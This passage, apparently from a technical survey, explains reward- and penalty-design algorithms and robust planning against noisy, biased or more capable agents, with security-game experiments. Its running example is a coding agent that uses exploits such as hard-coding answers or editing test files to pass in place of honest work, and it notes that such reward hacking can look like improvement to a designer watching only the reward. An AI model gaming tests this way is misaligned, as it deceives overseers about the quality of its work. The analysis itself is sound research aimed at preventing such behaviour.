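These steps are simple because the bonus needed at one state doesn't depend on the bonuses further down the tree. This is because the smallest bonuses that work leave the agent no better off, from any state onwards, than it would be without them.

In the example, with units of 1, the first branch is worth 0 with fewer than 6 units and 10 with 6 or more. The other two are each worth 0 with fewer than 5 units and 7 with 5 or more. Trying every division of 10 units gives a highest total of 14, reached by giving 5 units to each of the last two branches.

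Rounding up can waste money. With units of 3, each of the three bonuses costs 6, so a budget of 10 pays for only one branch, and the designer gets 10/3. With a budget of 12, the designer can pay for the second and third branches and get 14/3 again. Because of this waste, STAR guarantees only that a designer with a budget of B + ε|S|, where |S| is the number of states, does at least as well as the optimum for a budget of B.

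The running time is at most proportional to

*|A| · |S| · k · (B/ε)³*

where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. To overspend by at most a fraction α of the budget, the designer sets ε to αB/|S|, which makes the last factor (|S|/α)³. For fixed |A| and k, doubling the number of states then multiplies the bound by 16, and halving the permitted overspending multiplies it by 8.

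A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With 100 states, two actions, k = 2 and 1 percent overspending, the formula gives an upper limit of 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. A designer with a problem of this size might accept 10 percent overspending, which divides the limit by 1,000.

### Deterministic problems with a finite horizon

The second class has no randomness and a fixed number of steps, but different paths can lead to the same state. STAR doesn't work here because it might assign the same state a different budget for each path to it.

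The algorithm for this class, DFAR, also works backwards, but it tracks rewards instead of budgets. For each state, it lists the pairs of totals that the agent and the designer could earn from there on. It deletes a pair if another is at least as good for both sides and better for one. At the starting state, it discards every pair in which the agent's total is more than B below what the agent would earn on its favourite path. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one with the highest total for the designer and works out the bonuses.

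In the earlier left-right example, DFAR keeps all three pairs of totals (8 and 2, 7 and 3.5, and 6 and 5, with the agent's total first) because no pair is better than another for both the agent and the designer. With a budget of 1, it finds a total of 3.5 for the designer, as before, and with a budget of 2, it finds 5.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but many paths have the same totals if rewards come in multiples of ε. When each reward is between 0 and 1 and there are H steps, no state needs more than about 2H/ε pairs. In that case DFAR finds the exact optimum, and its running time is at most proportional to

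*(|S| · |A| · H/ε) · log(|A| · H/ε)*

If the agent can return to earlier states, the first H in the bound becomes H². The method is fast only when ε isn't too small, and rewards with 20 decimal places would require an ε of 10⁻²⁰. An exact method for coarse rewards therefore doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of the general problem.

The designer rounds other rewards to multiples of ε. DFAR then needs a budget of B + Hε, and the designer's value is at most Hε below the optimum for a budget of B. With five steps and an ε of 0.01, the extra budget is 0.05 and the loss in value is at most 0.05.

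Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 randomly generated problems with five layers of ten states, and ten actions in each state. Its average result was always between the guaranteed minimum and the true optimum, and it approached the optimum as ε shrank. They could find the true optimum because five steps with ten actions each give only 100,000 paths, few enough to search completely. With twenty steps there would be 10²⁰ paths, while the bound on DFAR's running time would grow only about 20-fold. The simulations drew the agent's and the designer's rewards independently, so they don't show how much a budget would achieve when the two sides' interests systematically conflict.

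## Algorithms that search for good rewards and penalties

The algorithms for trees and deterministic problems have guarantees because they exploit the special structure of those problems. In most larger problems, designers have to use a search that finds a good reward without proving it is the best one.

### Simulating each candidate

The simplest search tries several candidate rewards, simulates the agent under each, scores its behaviour by true utility and keeps the reward that scores highest. Singh and colleagues found their rewards for the Boxes experiment this way. The method assumes only that the simulated agent behaves like the real one and that the designer can score what it does. Jumps and ties in the agent's choices don't cause problems, because the designer observes those choices instead of deriving them from a formula.

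The candidates must be close enough together that at least one falls in the good range. The coding agent works honestly for any λ between 2 and 7, so a designer who tries 0, 4, 8 and 12 will find a good penalty. If exploit B earned 13 points instead of 9, honest work would begin only at λ = 6, and none of those four values would be in the good range.

The number of trials also grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight takes 1,000 trials with three weights and ten trillion with 13. Gradient methods avoid this by starting from one reward and calculating which small change to all the weights would increase true utility fastest.

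### Gradients through a planning agent

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, presents such a method for the optimal reward problem, called PGRD ("policy gradient for reward design"). It improves the reward while the agent is acting. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and gives each available action a score Q. It then chooses by *softmax*, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the *temperature*. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest score, and its choices become more random as τ rises.

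Softmax makes a gradient possible by smoothing out the jumps described earlier. A small change in the reward slightly changes the scores, and therefore the probabilities.

PGRD multiplies two effects:

*effect of the reward on true utility = (effect of the action probabilities on true utility) × (effect of the reward on the action probabilities)*

The agent estimates the effect of its action probabilities from experience. If the designer's reward tends to arrive soon after an action, making that action more likely probably helps. The effect of the reward on those probabilities comes from the planner. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as eating or visiting a neglected place. Raising one weight by a small amount then raises an action's score in proportion to how much of that feature the agent expects to collect if it takes the action. The planner can therefore add up features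 in the same pass in which it adds up rewards:

*∇Q(d steps) = features of this step + γ × average of ∇Q(d − 1 steps) over the possible next states*

Here ∇Q lists how the score changes with each weight, γ is the discount factor, and the calculation assumes that the agent takes its best action in each next state.

The researchers tested PGRD on a version of the worm-eating bird described earlier. Food was never more than six steps away, and the bird started with the designer's own reward. Changing that reward didn't help a bird that planned six steps ahead. At every shorter planning depth, birds that adapted their reward did significantly better than birds that kept the original.

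When the reward had a separate number for every situation and action, birds at every planning depth approached optimal behaviour. With a compact reward, based on eating and on how long ago the bird had last visited a place or acted there, birds that planned three to five steps ahead reached the optimum sooner, but birds that planned fewer steps never reached it.

In another test, the bird's model of the grid left out the walls between corridors. Learning then took more than ten times as long, and deeper planning made it slower still. All the birds eventually behaved optimally, because a reward that can be set separately for each situation and action can make up for any error in the model. The researchers had to start these birds with small random rewards, because birds that started with the designer's own reward explored too poorly to learn much about how to improve it.

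Sorg and colleagues prove that PGRD converges if, among other conditions, the agent's model stays fixed and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. It typically converges to a local optimum, a reward that no small change can improve. The designer has to know the agent's planning procedure, because the gradient passes through it.

### Rewards that learn alongside the agent

Many agents learn by adjusting their policy with gradient steps rather than planning with a fixed procedure. The reward then affects their behaviour through every later update, and this effect is difficult to trace. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) trace it through only one update.

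They distinguish the task reward, which the designer cares about, from a learned reward that a neural network produces. Each round has three steps:

- The agent acts, then changes its policy weights from θ to θ′ in the direction that increases the sum of the two rewards.
- The algorithm calculates how the task reward under θ′ would have differed if the learned reward had been slightly different. By the chain rule, this is the effect of θ′ on the task reward times the effect of the learned reward on θ′.
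- It changes the learned reward in the direction that increases the task reward.

To save data, the last two steps reuse the behaviour from the first and correct for the change in policy.

This procedure evaluates a reward by its effect on the next update, not by the agent's best response. It may therefore undervalue rewards whose benefits take a long time to appear, such as the reward for fishing in the worm-and-fish experiment.

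On 15 Atari video games, agents with the learned reward outscored agents with only the task reward in every game, and by more than ten percent in nine. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for it and four values of another setting and plotted the best results, while the other agents used standard settings. A constant bonus for staying alive did better than the learned reward in two of the games.

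The researchers did no such per-task tuning in five simulated robot tasks, where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance in four tasks and reduced it in the fifth, which involved a four-legged "ant". A policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards in three tasks, worse in one and better in one. The learned reward must therefore have captured much of what the tasks required.

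### Differentiating through the best response

A designer can also calculate how the best response itself changes, without following the updates that lead to it. Let V(x, y) be what the agent earns with reward settings x and policy settings y, and let y\* be its best response. At a smooth maximum, a small change in y has no first-order effect on V, so ∂V/∂y = 0. This has to remain true when x changes and y\* changes with it:

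*∂²V/∂x∂y + (dy\*/dx) × ∂²V/∂y² = 0*

Solving for dy\*/dx and applying the chain rule gives the slope of the designer's payoff W:

*dW/dx = ∂W/∂x − (∂²V/∂x∂y) × (∂²V/∂y²)⁻¹ × ∂W/∂y*

The term ∂W/∂x is all that a patching designer considers. The rest is the effect of the agent's response.

For example, suppose the coding agent can make any number of edits y, including fractions. It maximizes V = 12y − 2y² − λy, where λy is the penalty, while true utility is 2y − y², which is highest at one edit. With λ at 4, the agent makes two edits. Since ∂²V/∂y² is −4 and ∂²V/∂λ∂y is −1, each unit increase in λ removes a quarter of an edit. At two edits, true utility falls at a rate of 2 per edit, so raising λ increases true utility at a rate of 2 × ¼ = 0.5. This rate reaches zero at λ = 8, where the agent makes one edit.

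The formula divides by the agent's curvature, so it fails when the curvature is zero. In the original coding example, exploit B and honest work tie at λ = 2. Every random mixture of the two then earns the agent the same amount, so the curvature between them is zero and the best response is not unique. The formula is also hard to apply to large policies because it requires inverting the curvature matrix, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million settings.

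### Human feedback as a two-level problem

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual procedure is a repeated cycle in which an agent trains on a reward model, people compare pairs of its behaviours, and developers refit the reward model to predict those comparisons.

People can compare only what the agent does, which depends on the reward model, but ordinary refitting treats their comparisons as fixed data. If the model overrates speed, for example, the next comparisons will mostly show fast behaviour and may reveal little about careful behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore argue that choosing the reward model should be the outer level of a two-level problem. At the inner level, the agent finds its best response to that model, which generates the behaviour people compare. Their gradient includes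 the effect of the reward model on this data, which ordinary refitting leaves out.

The method was tested on one simulated walking task and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers compared behaviours using the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness added. The method needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than existing methods. After half a million steps, its agent could open the door, while an agent trained with an established method got stuck.

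Their objective, however, measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices between behaviours that the model itself brings about, which is not quite the same as true utility. A reward model could improve its score by leading the agent to behaviours that are easy to compare, whether or not people like them, just as an overconfident prediction made the coin more predictable. The robot experiments are somewhat reassuring because the researchers judged those agents by the true reward.

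The theory assumes that the agent has a unique best response and that the curvature there stays away from zero. It also assumes that the designer can obtain the required derivatives exactly, but in practice the designer has to estimate them from samples.

### Charging for the value gap

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid inverting the curvature by turning the two-level problem into a single one. Their solver chooses the reward r and the policy π together:

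*Maximize W(r, π) − c × [V\*(r) − V(π; r)]*

V\*(r) is the most the agent could earn under r, and V(π; r) is what it earns by following π. The difference, called the *value gap*, is zero if π is a best response and positive otherwise, so the charge c discourages the solver from relying on behaviour the agent would not choose.

The "penalty" in the paper's title is this charge, which is **not subtracted from the agent's reward**. In the coding example, λ changes the agent's reward, while c appears only in the designer's calculation.

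If c is too small, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose again that the designer cannot raise λ above 1.5, so the best achievable true utility is −5, from exploit A. At λ = 1.5, honest work earns the agent 5.5 and exploit B earns it 6. With c = 10, honest work scores 6 − 10 × (6 − 5.5) = 1 in the solver's objective, which beats −5, so the solution is λ = 1.5 with honest work. But a real agent given that penalty would use exploit B, for a true utility of −8. The error disappears once c exceeds 22.

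Shen and colleagues prove that if the designer's payoff always lies between −M and M, a charge of 2M/δ keeps the value gap at or below δ. With M = 8, a charge of 40 limits the gap to 0.4. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a small loss. If the limit on λ were 1.99, the gap for honest work would be only 0.01, and c would have to exceed 1,100. Increasing c also raises the bound on the number of steps, at least in proportion.

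Each step approximately solves the agent's problem for the current reward, then adjusts r and π slightly. This requires only first derivatives. For λ, the slope of the value gap is the number of edits under π minus the number under the agent's best response. At λ = 1.5, π is honest work, with 1 edit, and the best response is exploit B, with 2. The slope is therefore −1, so raising λ by 0.1 reduces the gap by 0.1.

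The researchers tested the method on an incentive-design problem in which two players with opposed interests respond to the designer. The players' response is an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own policy, and the solver penalizes any gain still available to either one. The problem had ten states and five actions per player, for a total of 250 combinations of state and actions. The players' original rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the designer could add up to 0.2 for each combination.

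In five random environments, the value-gap method and an earlier method based on meta-gradients both found incentives that led to an approximate equilibrium. Both gave the designer a higher reward than a constant incentive did, and the value-gap method gave the highest. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the size of the improvement, and results from random environments are weak evidence of how much a designer would gain in a real one.

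A separate test used ten random leader-follower games with 100 states each. The value-gap method earned the leader more than a procedure in which each player improved its own payoff against the other's current behaviour, because the leader anticipated the follower's response instead of reacting to it.

### The softened agent

Differentiating through the best response requires the response to be unique and to change smoothly. The value-gap method does not require uniqueness if all best responses have the same effect on the gradient, but its convergence theorem also requires smoothness. *Entropy regularization* makes the best response both unique and smooth. It rewards the agent for acting randomly by adding τ times the *entropy* of its choices to its objective. Entropy is zero for a definite choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision, the best response is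 then exactly the softmax rule. The agent takes tied actions with equal probability, so ties no longer make the best response ambiguous.

Shen and colleagues prove that this kind of regularization makes the best policy in a Markov decision process unique. They also prove that, under further conditions, the policy changes by at most a constant times 1/τ for each unit of change in the reward settings, where τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles this limit, and at a temperature of zero there is no guaranteed limit.

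The computed penalty is optimal for this softened agent but may not be optimal for one that always picks the highest score. The next table shows the difference for the coding agent with an enforcement cost of 0.1λ.

| Temperature | Best λ for the softened agent | Designer's value with that agent | Value if the agent optimizes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.23 | 5.51 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 5.62 | 5.64 |
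| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.72 | 5.73 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 2 | Approaching 5.8 | Approaching 5.8 |

The softened agent still uses exploit B sometimes when λ is slightly above 2, so the designer adds a safety margin. If the real agent never makes such mistakes, the designer loses at most 0.3 points here by adding the margin.

The mismatch does more harm when λ cannot exceed 1.5 and enforcement is free. At a temperature of 1, average true utility is −5.07 without a penalty and −2.99 at λ = 1.5, because the softened agent already works honestly a third of the time, so the designer would choose 1.5. A perfect optimizer would then use exploit B every time, and true utility would be −8.

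Lowering the temperature brings the softened agent closer to the perfect one but makes the search harder. With τ at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, true utility is almost completely flat, so the gradient hardly helps the designer. Developers often add an entropy bonus during training to encourage exploration, so sometimes the softened agent is the real one. But if they later deploy the agent so that it always takes its most likely action, they will have computed the penalty for a different agent from the one they deployed.

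### Where the search stops

The theorems for these methods usually guarantee convergence to a *stationary point*, where no small change to the reward gives a first-order improvement. A stationary point can be the best reward overall, the best only among nearby rewards, or neither. The worst-case hardness results make it unlikely that any fast method always finds the best reward overall.

For the softened coding agent, the slope has a simple form:

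*slope of average true utility in λ = −(covariance of true utility and edits) / τ*

The covariance, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is positive if actions with more edits tend to have higher true utility. Without a penalty and at a temperature of 1, the agent almost always uses one of the two exploits. Exploit A involves more edits than B but does less damage, so the covariance is positive and the gradient points towards a *lower* penalty.

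A designer who starts at λ = 0.3 and takes small steps therefore reaches a stationary point at λ = 0, where the average true utility is −5.07. A designer who starts at λ = 0.5 reaches a different stationary point near λ = 5, where the average is 4.73.

In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), Wei, Han and Fu show the same problem with several agents. A leader offers bonuses to followers who each solve their own Markov decision process. The followers do not affect one another, but the leader's payoff depends on what they do together. Their method uses the value gap and assumes optimistic tie-breaking. They leave the pessimistic version to future work.

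In a small example, one follower needs a bonus of 1 to do what the leader wants and the other needs 2. The leader gains 5 if one complies and 6 if both do, minus the bonuses.

| Bonuses offered | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. A leader who starts with no bonuses sees only that a small bonus costs money and changes nothing.

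Wei and colleagues also ran their algorithm on two simulated robots in a 6×6 grid. The robots earned 10 for reaching a main goal and 8 for reaching either of two lesser ones, but the leader wanted both robots to end at the lesser goals. Every run began with bonuses of 2, and the runs differed only in the solver's starting policies.

| Starting policies | Final bonuses | Leader's payoff after costs |
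|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the first bonuses | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Policies best for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach a lesser goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

In all three runs, the robots' final policies were within 0.0003 of optimal for the robots, so this check could not distinguish the good result from the bad ones. The worst result came from starting with what the robots would actually do, which seems the natural choice. A designer can reduce the risk of a bad result by running the search from several starting points and comparing the payoffs.

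### Language models that propose rewards

Gradient methods adjust the weights of features that the designer has already chosen, so they cannot add a new feature when the reward needs one. Language models can add features because they write the reward as code and can use a description of the task or a record of what the agent did.

The recent systems described earlier, such as the one that taught a robot to press a button, combine this with direct search. Because such a system observes each trained agent, the agent's response to the rewards and penalties doesn't have to be smooth or unique. But the search isn't guaranteed to converge either, and each candidate requires a full training run.

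Adding a feature to the reward can solve a problem that changing the weights can't. With λ limited to 1.5, the coding agent won't work honestly under any penalty on edits. Suppose a language model finds hard-coded answers in a program produced by exploit B and proposes subtracting 10 points for them. At λ = 1.5, exploit B then earns −4, exploit A earns 4.5 and honest work earns 5.5, so the agent works honestly.

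In the robot experiments, the later revisions mostly adjusted existing weights. A gradient method could make those adjustments, leaving the language model to propose new terms. With or without a gradient method, the search needs a reliable score. A language model that revises rewards only to raise a benchmark score may leave unnatural movements, like those of the simulated humanoids, uncorrected.

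## Penalties fitted to the wrong model of the agent

Each of these searches finds a reward for one particular agent, which the designer either simulates or describes with a formula. The deployed agent may be more capable and find options that the modeled agent missed. It may be noisy and sometimes pick an option that isn't its best. Or it may be biased and make the same kind of mistake every time, such as giving a penalty too little weight. Any of these differences can turn a good penalty into a bad one, even if the designer knows the true utility exactly.

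The next table gives the true utility that five penalties would produce in the coding example, ignoring enforcement costs. The noisy agent follows the softmax rule at a temperature of 1, and the biased agent behaves as if the penalty were half its actual size.

| Penalty strength λ | Agent that hasn't found exploit B | Perfect optimizer | Noisy agent | Biased agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | −8 | −3.0 | −5 |
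| 2.1 | 6 | 6 | −0.7 | −8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2.2 | −8 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 6 |

A penalty of 5 does at least as well as the others with every agent in the table. But a designer who had seen only the agent in the first column would have no reason to prefer 5 to 1.5, and would choose 1.5 if there were enforcement costs.

### Agents that find more options

Suppose the designer tests the coding agent many times at λ = 1.5 and sees honest work every time. A later version searches better and finds exploit B, which scores 6 points against 5.5 for honest work. The agent switches to the exploit, and true utility falls by 14 points. The penalized reward rises by half a point, so a designer who monitors only that reward sees a slight improvement.

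The drop is sudden because the agent never uses exploit B before discovering it and always uses it afterward. If the designer runs many copies that discover the exploit at different times, average true utility declines gradually.

A stronger penalty can protect the designer against an exploit the agent might find. With the enforcement cost of 0.1λ, a penalty of 1.26 gives the designer 5.874 points as long as the agent doesn't find exploit B, while a penalty of 2.01 gives 5.799 whether it does or not. The stronger penalty gives up 0.075 points to prevent a loss of 14, so it is the better choice if the chance of discovery exceeds about half a percent. However, the designer can't calculate this without already knowing about exploit B.

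An agent can also become more capable by making fewer mistakes among the options it knows. Lowering the temperature of the noisy coding agent has this effect:

| Temperature | True utility at λ = 1.5 | True utility at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | −4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | −7.9 | 6.0 |

As the agent improves, it gets closer to its best response, which is exploit B at a penalty of 1.5 and honest work at a penalty of 3. The same improvement therefore harms the designer under the lower penalty and helps under the higher one. A designer could use this by comparing weaker and stronger versions of an agent under the same penalty. If true utility falls as the agent improves, the best response is probably a bad one. This check won't detect an exploit that none of the versions has found.

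Short tests can also make a reward look safer than it is. In Beigi and colleagues' model, cheating became more common as training continued. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, larger penalties delayed the first loophole but prevented few loopholes overall. Neither result shows whether the cause was a more capable model or just more time to search.

Rewards designed for a weak agent can become useless or harmful when the agent learns to plan further ahead. This happened with the worm-eating bird's bonus for searching and the coding agent's bonus for diagnosis.

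### Agents that choose noisily

The previous section used softmax to make a computation smooth. Economists and psychologists use the same rule to describe how people choose, and call it *quantal response*. Under this rule, people often make small mistakes but rarely make ones that greatly reduce their payoff.

At λ = 2.1, honest work scores only 0.1 points more than exploit B. A perfect optimizer would still choose honest work every time, but the noisy agent chooses it 51 percent of the time and exploit B 47 percent of the time, which gives an average true utility of −0.7.

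At λ = 5, honest work scores 2, doing nothing scores 0 and exploit B scores −1. The noisy agent now works honestly 84 percent of the time, does nothing 11 percent and uses exploit B 4 percent. Average true utility is 4.7, about the highest any penalty can achieve with this agent. With stronger penalties, the agent more often does nothing instead of working honestly, and that loss outweighs the benefit of using exploit B less.

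In this example, underestimating the agent's noise is worse than overestimating it. A designer who expects a perfect optimizer but gets a noisy agent chooses 2.1 instead of 5 and loses 5.4 points. The opposite mistake lost at most 0.3 points in the previous section, except when λ was capped at 1.5 and the mistake led to exploit B.

Noise in the agent's choices does the designer a lot of harm because exploit B is only slightly worse than honest work for the agent but 14 points worse for the designer. If the two sides had exactly opposed interests, any mistake by the agent would help the designer. Mistakes are dangerous when an option is almost as good as the best one for the agent but much worse for the designer.

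### Agents with a consistent bias

The biased agent in the first table behaves as if λ were half its actual value, so it starts working honestly at λ = 4 instead of 2 and stops at 14 instead of 7. A designer who knows this can correct for it by doubling the penalty. Averaging over more trials wouldn't help a designer who doesn't know it, because the agent errs in the same direction every time.

If the designer doesn't know the direction of the bias, a single penalty may not be enough. An agent that feels half the penalty needs a λ above 4, and one that feels twice the penalty needs a λ below 3.5, so no value works for both. The designer's best choice is λ = 3.74, which produces honest work from any agent that feels between 54 and 187 percent of the penalty.

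### Guards, doors and human players

Some of the best evidence on noise and bias comes from airport security. Los Angeles International Airport began using a system called ARMOR to randomize its patrols in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service began using a similar one in October 2009. Both systems model a game in which the security force (the leader) commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker (the follower) watches and then attacks. They assumed that attackers choose perfectly.

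In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption with 218 people playing 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, which stood for the airport's eight terminals, and each player picked one door to rob. At one door, for example, a successful player gained 3 points and the pirates lost 5, while a player who ran into a pirate lost 3 and the pirates gained 1. The players in the main experiments were engineering students, who won or lost 15 cents per point.

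The researchers compared several plans for placing the pirates. One was optimal against a perfect player who breaks ties in the pirates' favour. Another, called COBRA, allowed for noise by assuming that the player might pick any door within 2.5 points of the best one. It maximized the pirates' result in the worst of these cases, which usually meant planning for three or four doors instead of one.

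COBRA could also allow for *anchoring*, a bias in which people start from the belief that all possibilities are equally likely and adjust too little when they see evidence:

*believed probability = α × equal probability + (1 − α) × actual probability*

Three pirates spread evenly over eight doors would guard each door 37.5 percent of the time. With α = 0.37, a player who sees that a door is guarded 60 percent of the time acts as if the figure were about 52 percent, and treats 10 percent as about 20 percent. The player therefore overrates well-guarded doors and underrates poorly guarded ones.

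For one set of payoffs, the researchers showed players the exact probabilities. The plan designed for perfect players earned the pirates an average of −2.19 points per game, while a version of COBRA with α fixed at 0.37 earned −0.33. Nearly all the averages were negative because three pirates can't protect eight doors. This version of COBRA also did better than one that made no allowance for anchoring, on the grounds that players knew the true probabilities. Across this set of payoffs and a similar one, it significantly outperformed every other plan whenever players had seen at least five rounds of guarding.

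The plan for perfect players significantly outperformed all the others in one case, when players saw the exact probabilities in a third set of payoffs. Near-best choices by the players did less damage to the pirates in that set. Pita and colleagues later found settings for COBRA that beat this plan, but they chose those settings after seeing the results, which makes the evidence weaker. In a fourth set, the two sides had exactly opposed interests, so allowing for noise didn't change the plan. Allowing for anchoring helped when players had seen five rounds and hurt when they had seen twenty or knew the exact probabilities.

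These experiments show that planning for a perfect optimizer can lower the planner's payoff, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers chose three of the four sets of payoffs partly because small deviations by the player would hurt the pirates. They also chose the 2.5-point allowance partly to make COBRA's plans differ from the others.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar game played online, again with eight targets and three guards, and compares more detailed models of the players. One model drew on *prospect theory*, which describes how people tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and how a loss typically feels a little more than twice as bad as an equal gain feels good.

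One gate in their game was guarded 59 percent of the time. A player who chose it gained 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded, so it was worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.5 points on average. But Yang and colleagues cite typical values for how people feel about gains and losses, and by those values the gamble feels like a loss of about 0.9, even to a player who judges the probabilities correctly. Someone planning for perfect players would consider this gate tempting, when many people would avoid it.

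The other main model was quantal response. Yang and colleagues report that the guards did significantly better with a plan based on it than with COBRA, and that the new models fitted people's choices better than perfect optimization did. A modified version, in which players are especially drawn to the least guarded gate, did better still in some situations. Estimating how likely each choice was thus seems to have worked better here than assuming players would make whichever near-best choice was worst for the guards.

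However, a model fitted to past behaviour can go out of date. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that existing models learn from an attacker's earlier choices but ignore how the attacker will adapt after those choices succeed or fail. Some of the same researchers returned to worst-case planning as an alternative to building better models of human decisions in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues.

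A trained agent may make different mistakes from people choosing doors. For example, a language model that edits test files isn't obviously doing anything like anchoring on eight equally likely doors. But the designer of a penalty still needs to know which mistakes the agent makes, how large they are and whether they tend in one direction.

### Planning for every near-best response

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies worst-case planning in general. The leader assumes that the follower will pick whichever option is worst for the leader among those scoring less than δ below the follower's best. A *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best plan under this assumption.

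For the coding agent, the designer has to make honest work beat every rival by at least δ. Honest work beats exploit B by λ − 2 points and beats doing nothing by 7 − λ. With the enforcement cost of 0.1λ, the best choices are:

| Allowed shortfall δ | Best penalty λ | Guaranteed value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.70 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.55 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.46 |

Up to a shortfall of 2.5, protection lowers the designer's guaranteed value very little. Beyond that, no penalty makes honest work beat both exploit B and doing nothing by enough. The designer can still rule out exploit B but has to accept that the agent might do nothing, so the guaranteed value falls by 6 points.

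This designer has an exact optimum at λ = 2.5, whereas the pessimistic designer described earlier could get ever closer to λ = 2 without reaching a best choice. At λ = 2.5, exploit B scores exactly half a point less than honest work, and the definition leaves out options that fall short by exactly δ. Gan and colleagues prove that with this definition a best plan exists in every game with finitely many actions, for any δ above 0. If the definition included options that fall short by exactly δ, some games would have no best plan.

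They also bound how much payoff the leader gives up for robustness. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let the *inducibility gap* Δ be the largest number such that, for every action of the follower, the leader has a plan that makes that action best by at least Δ. If the follower's allowed shortfall δ is less than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with facing a perfect optimizer who breaks ties in the leader's favour. With a gap of 0.2 and an allowed shortfall of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.1.

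In the proof, the leader starts with the best plan for a perfect follower and moves a fraction δ/Δ of the way towards a plan that makes the desired action best by Δ. Because scores change linearly, the desired action then leads by at least δ. The same method works for the coding agent. Honest work ties with exploit B at λ = 2 and leads by 2.5 at λ = 4.5. To get a lead of 0.5, the designer moves a fifth of the way from 2 to 4.5, which gives λ = 2.5.

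This approach doesn't require the designer to know why the agent falls short. The agent might be noisy, misjudge the penalty or have slightly different rewards from those the designer assumed. If the designer allows for a shortfall of 2.1 and sets λ at 4.1, the agent that counts only half the penalty works honestly, even though the designer never modelled that bias.

No limit fully covers quantal response, because a noisy agent sometimes picks even very bad options. The robust plan can still work well. At λ = 4.5, it gives the designer an average of 4.6 from the noisy coding agent before enforcement costs, compared with 4.7 at the best penalty for that agent.

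A robust plan is much harder to compute than a plan for a perfect follower, which the leader can find by solving one linear program per follower action. The near-best responses could be any combination of actions, and 20 actions have about a million combinations. Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best robust plan is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose value is within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of follower actions. They also give an approximation method that is slower than polynomial time but faster than checking every combination.

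The simpler alternatives can do badly. In one of the paper's examples, the leader loses at least a quarter of the payoff scale by using the plan for a perfect follower, and at least as much by planning for the worst of *all* the follower's actions. The second plan is too cautious because it guards against actions the follower has strong reasons to avoid.

Optimistic tie-breaking is at least plausible for a single agent, which loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers when it faces a tie. It is harder to justify when several agents respond to one another, because the same reward can support more than one equilibrium, and the agents may not be indifferent between them. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore has the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. It also includes approximate equilibria, because the set of exact ones can change sharply when the leader's strategy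 changes slightly.

### Building a margin into the reward

For agents that act over many steps, Wu and colleagues look for the reward with the largest margin. In their network defence game, the defender adds bonuses to decoys. A set of bonuses has a *margin* of c if changing the bonuses by a total of c or less never changes the attacker's best policy.

The defender first computes the best value available with favourable tie-breaking, then finds the bonuses that achieve this value with the largest margin. Both steps are *mixed-integer linear programs*, linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take exponential time to solve, but commercial software often solves moderately sized ones quickly.

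In the coding example, the agent does honest work if it perceives a λ between 2 and 7. Ignoring enforcement costs, the designer would choose the midpoint, λ = 4.5, so the agent can misperceive λ by up to 2.5 in either direction without the designer losing anything.

Wu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for noisy attackers. If the defender's bonuses have a positive margin, the defender keeps at least this share of the value it would get from a perfect attacker:

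*1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))*

Here τ is the attacker's temperature, |A| is the number of actions in each state, γ is the discount factor, and b is how much more the attacker earns from its best policy than from the best deterministic policy that isn't optimal. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 1, the guaranteed share is 72 percent at a temperature of 0.01 and drops to zero at about 0.036. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the noise is small compared with how much more the attacker earns by following the intended policy.

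The tests of the method used two grid worlds and a network of computers, each with a bonus budget of 4. In every case, the ordinary plan and the plan with the largest margin were equally good against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. The next table shows the defender's payoff against other attackers.

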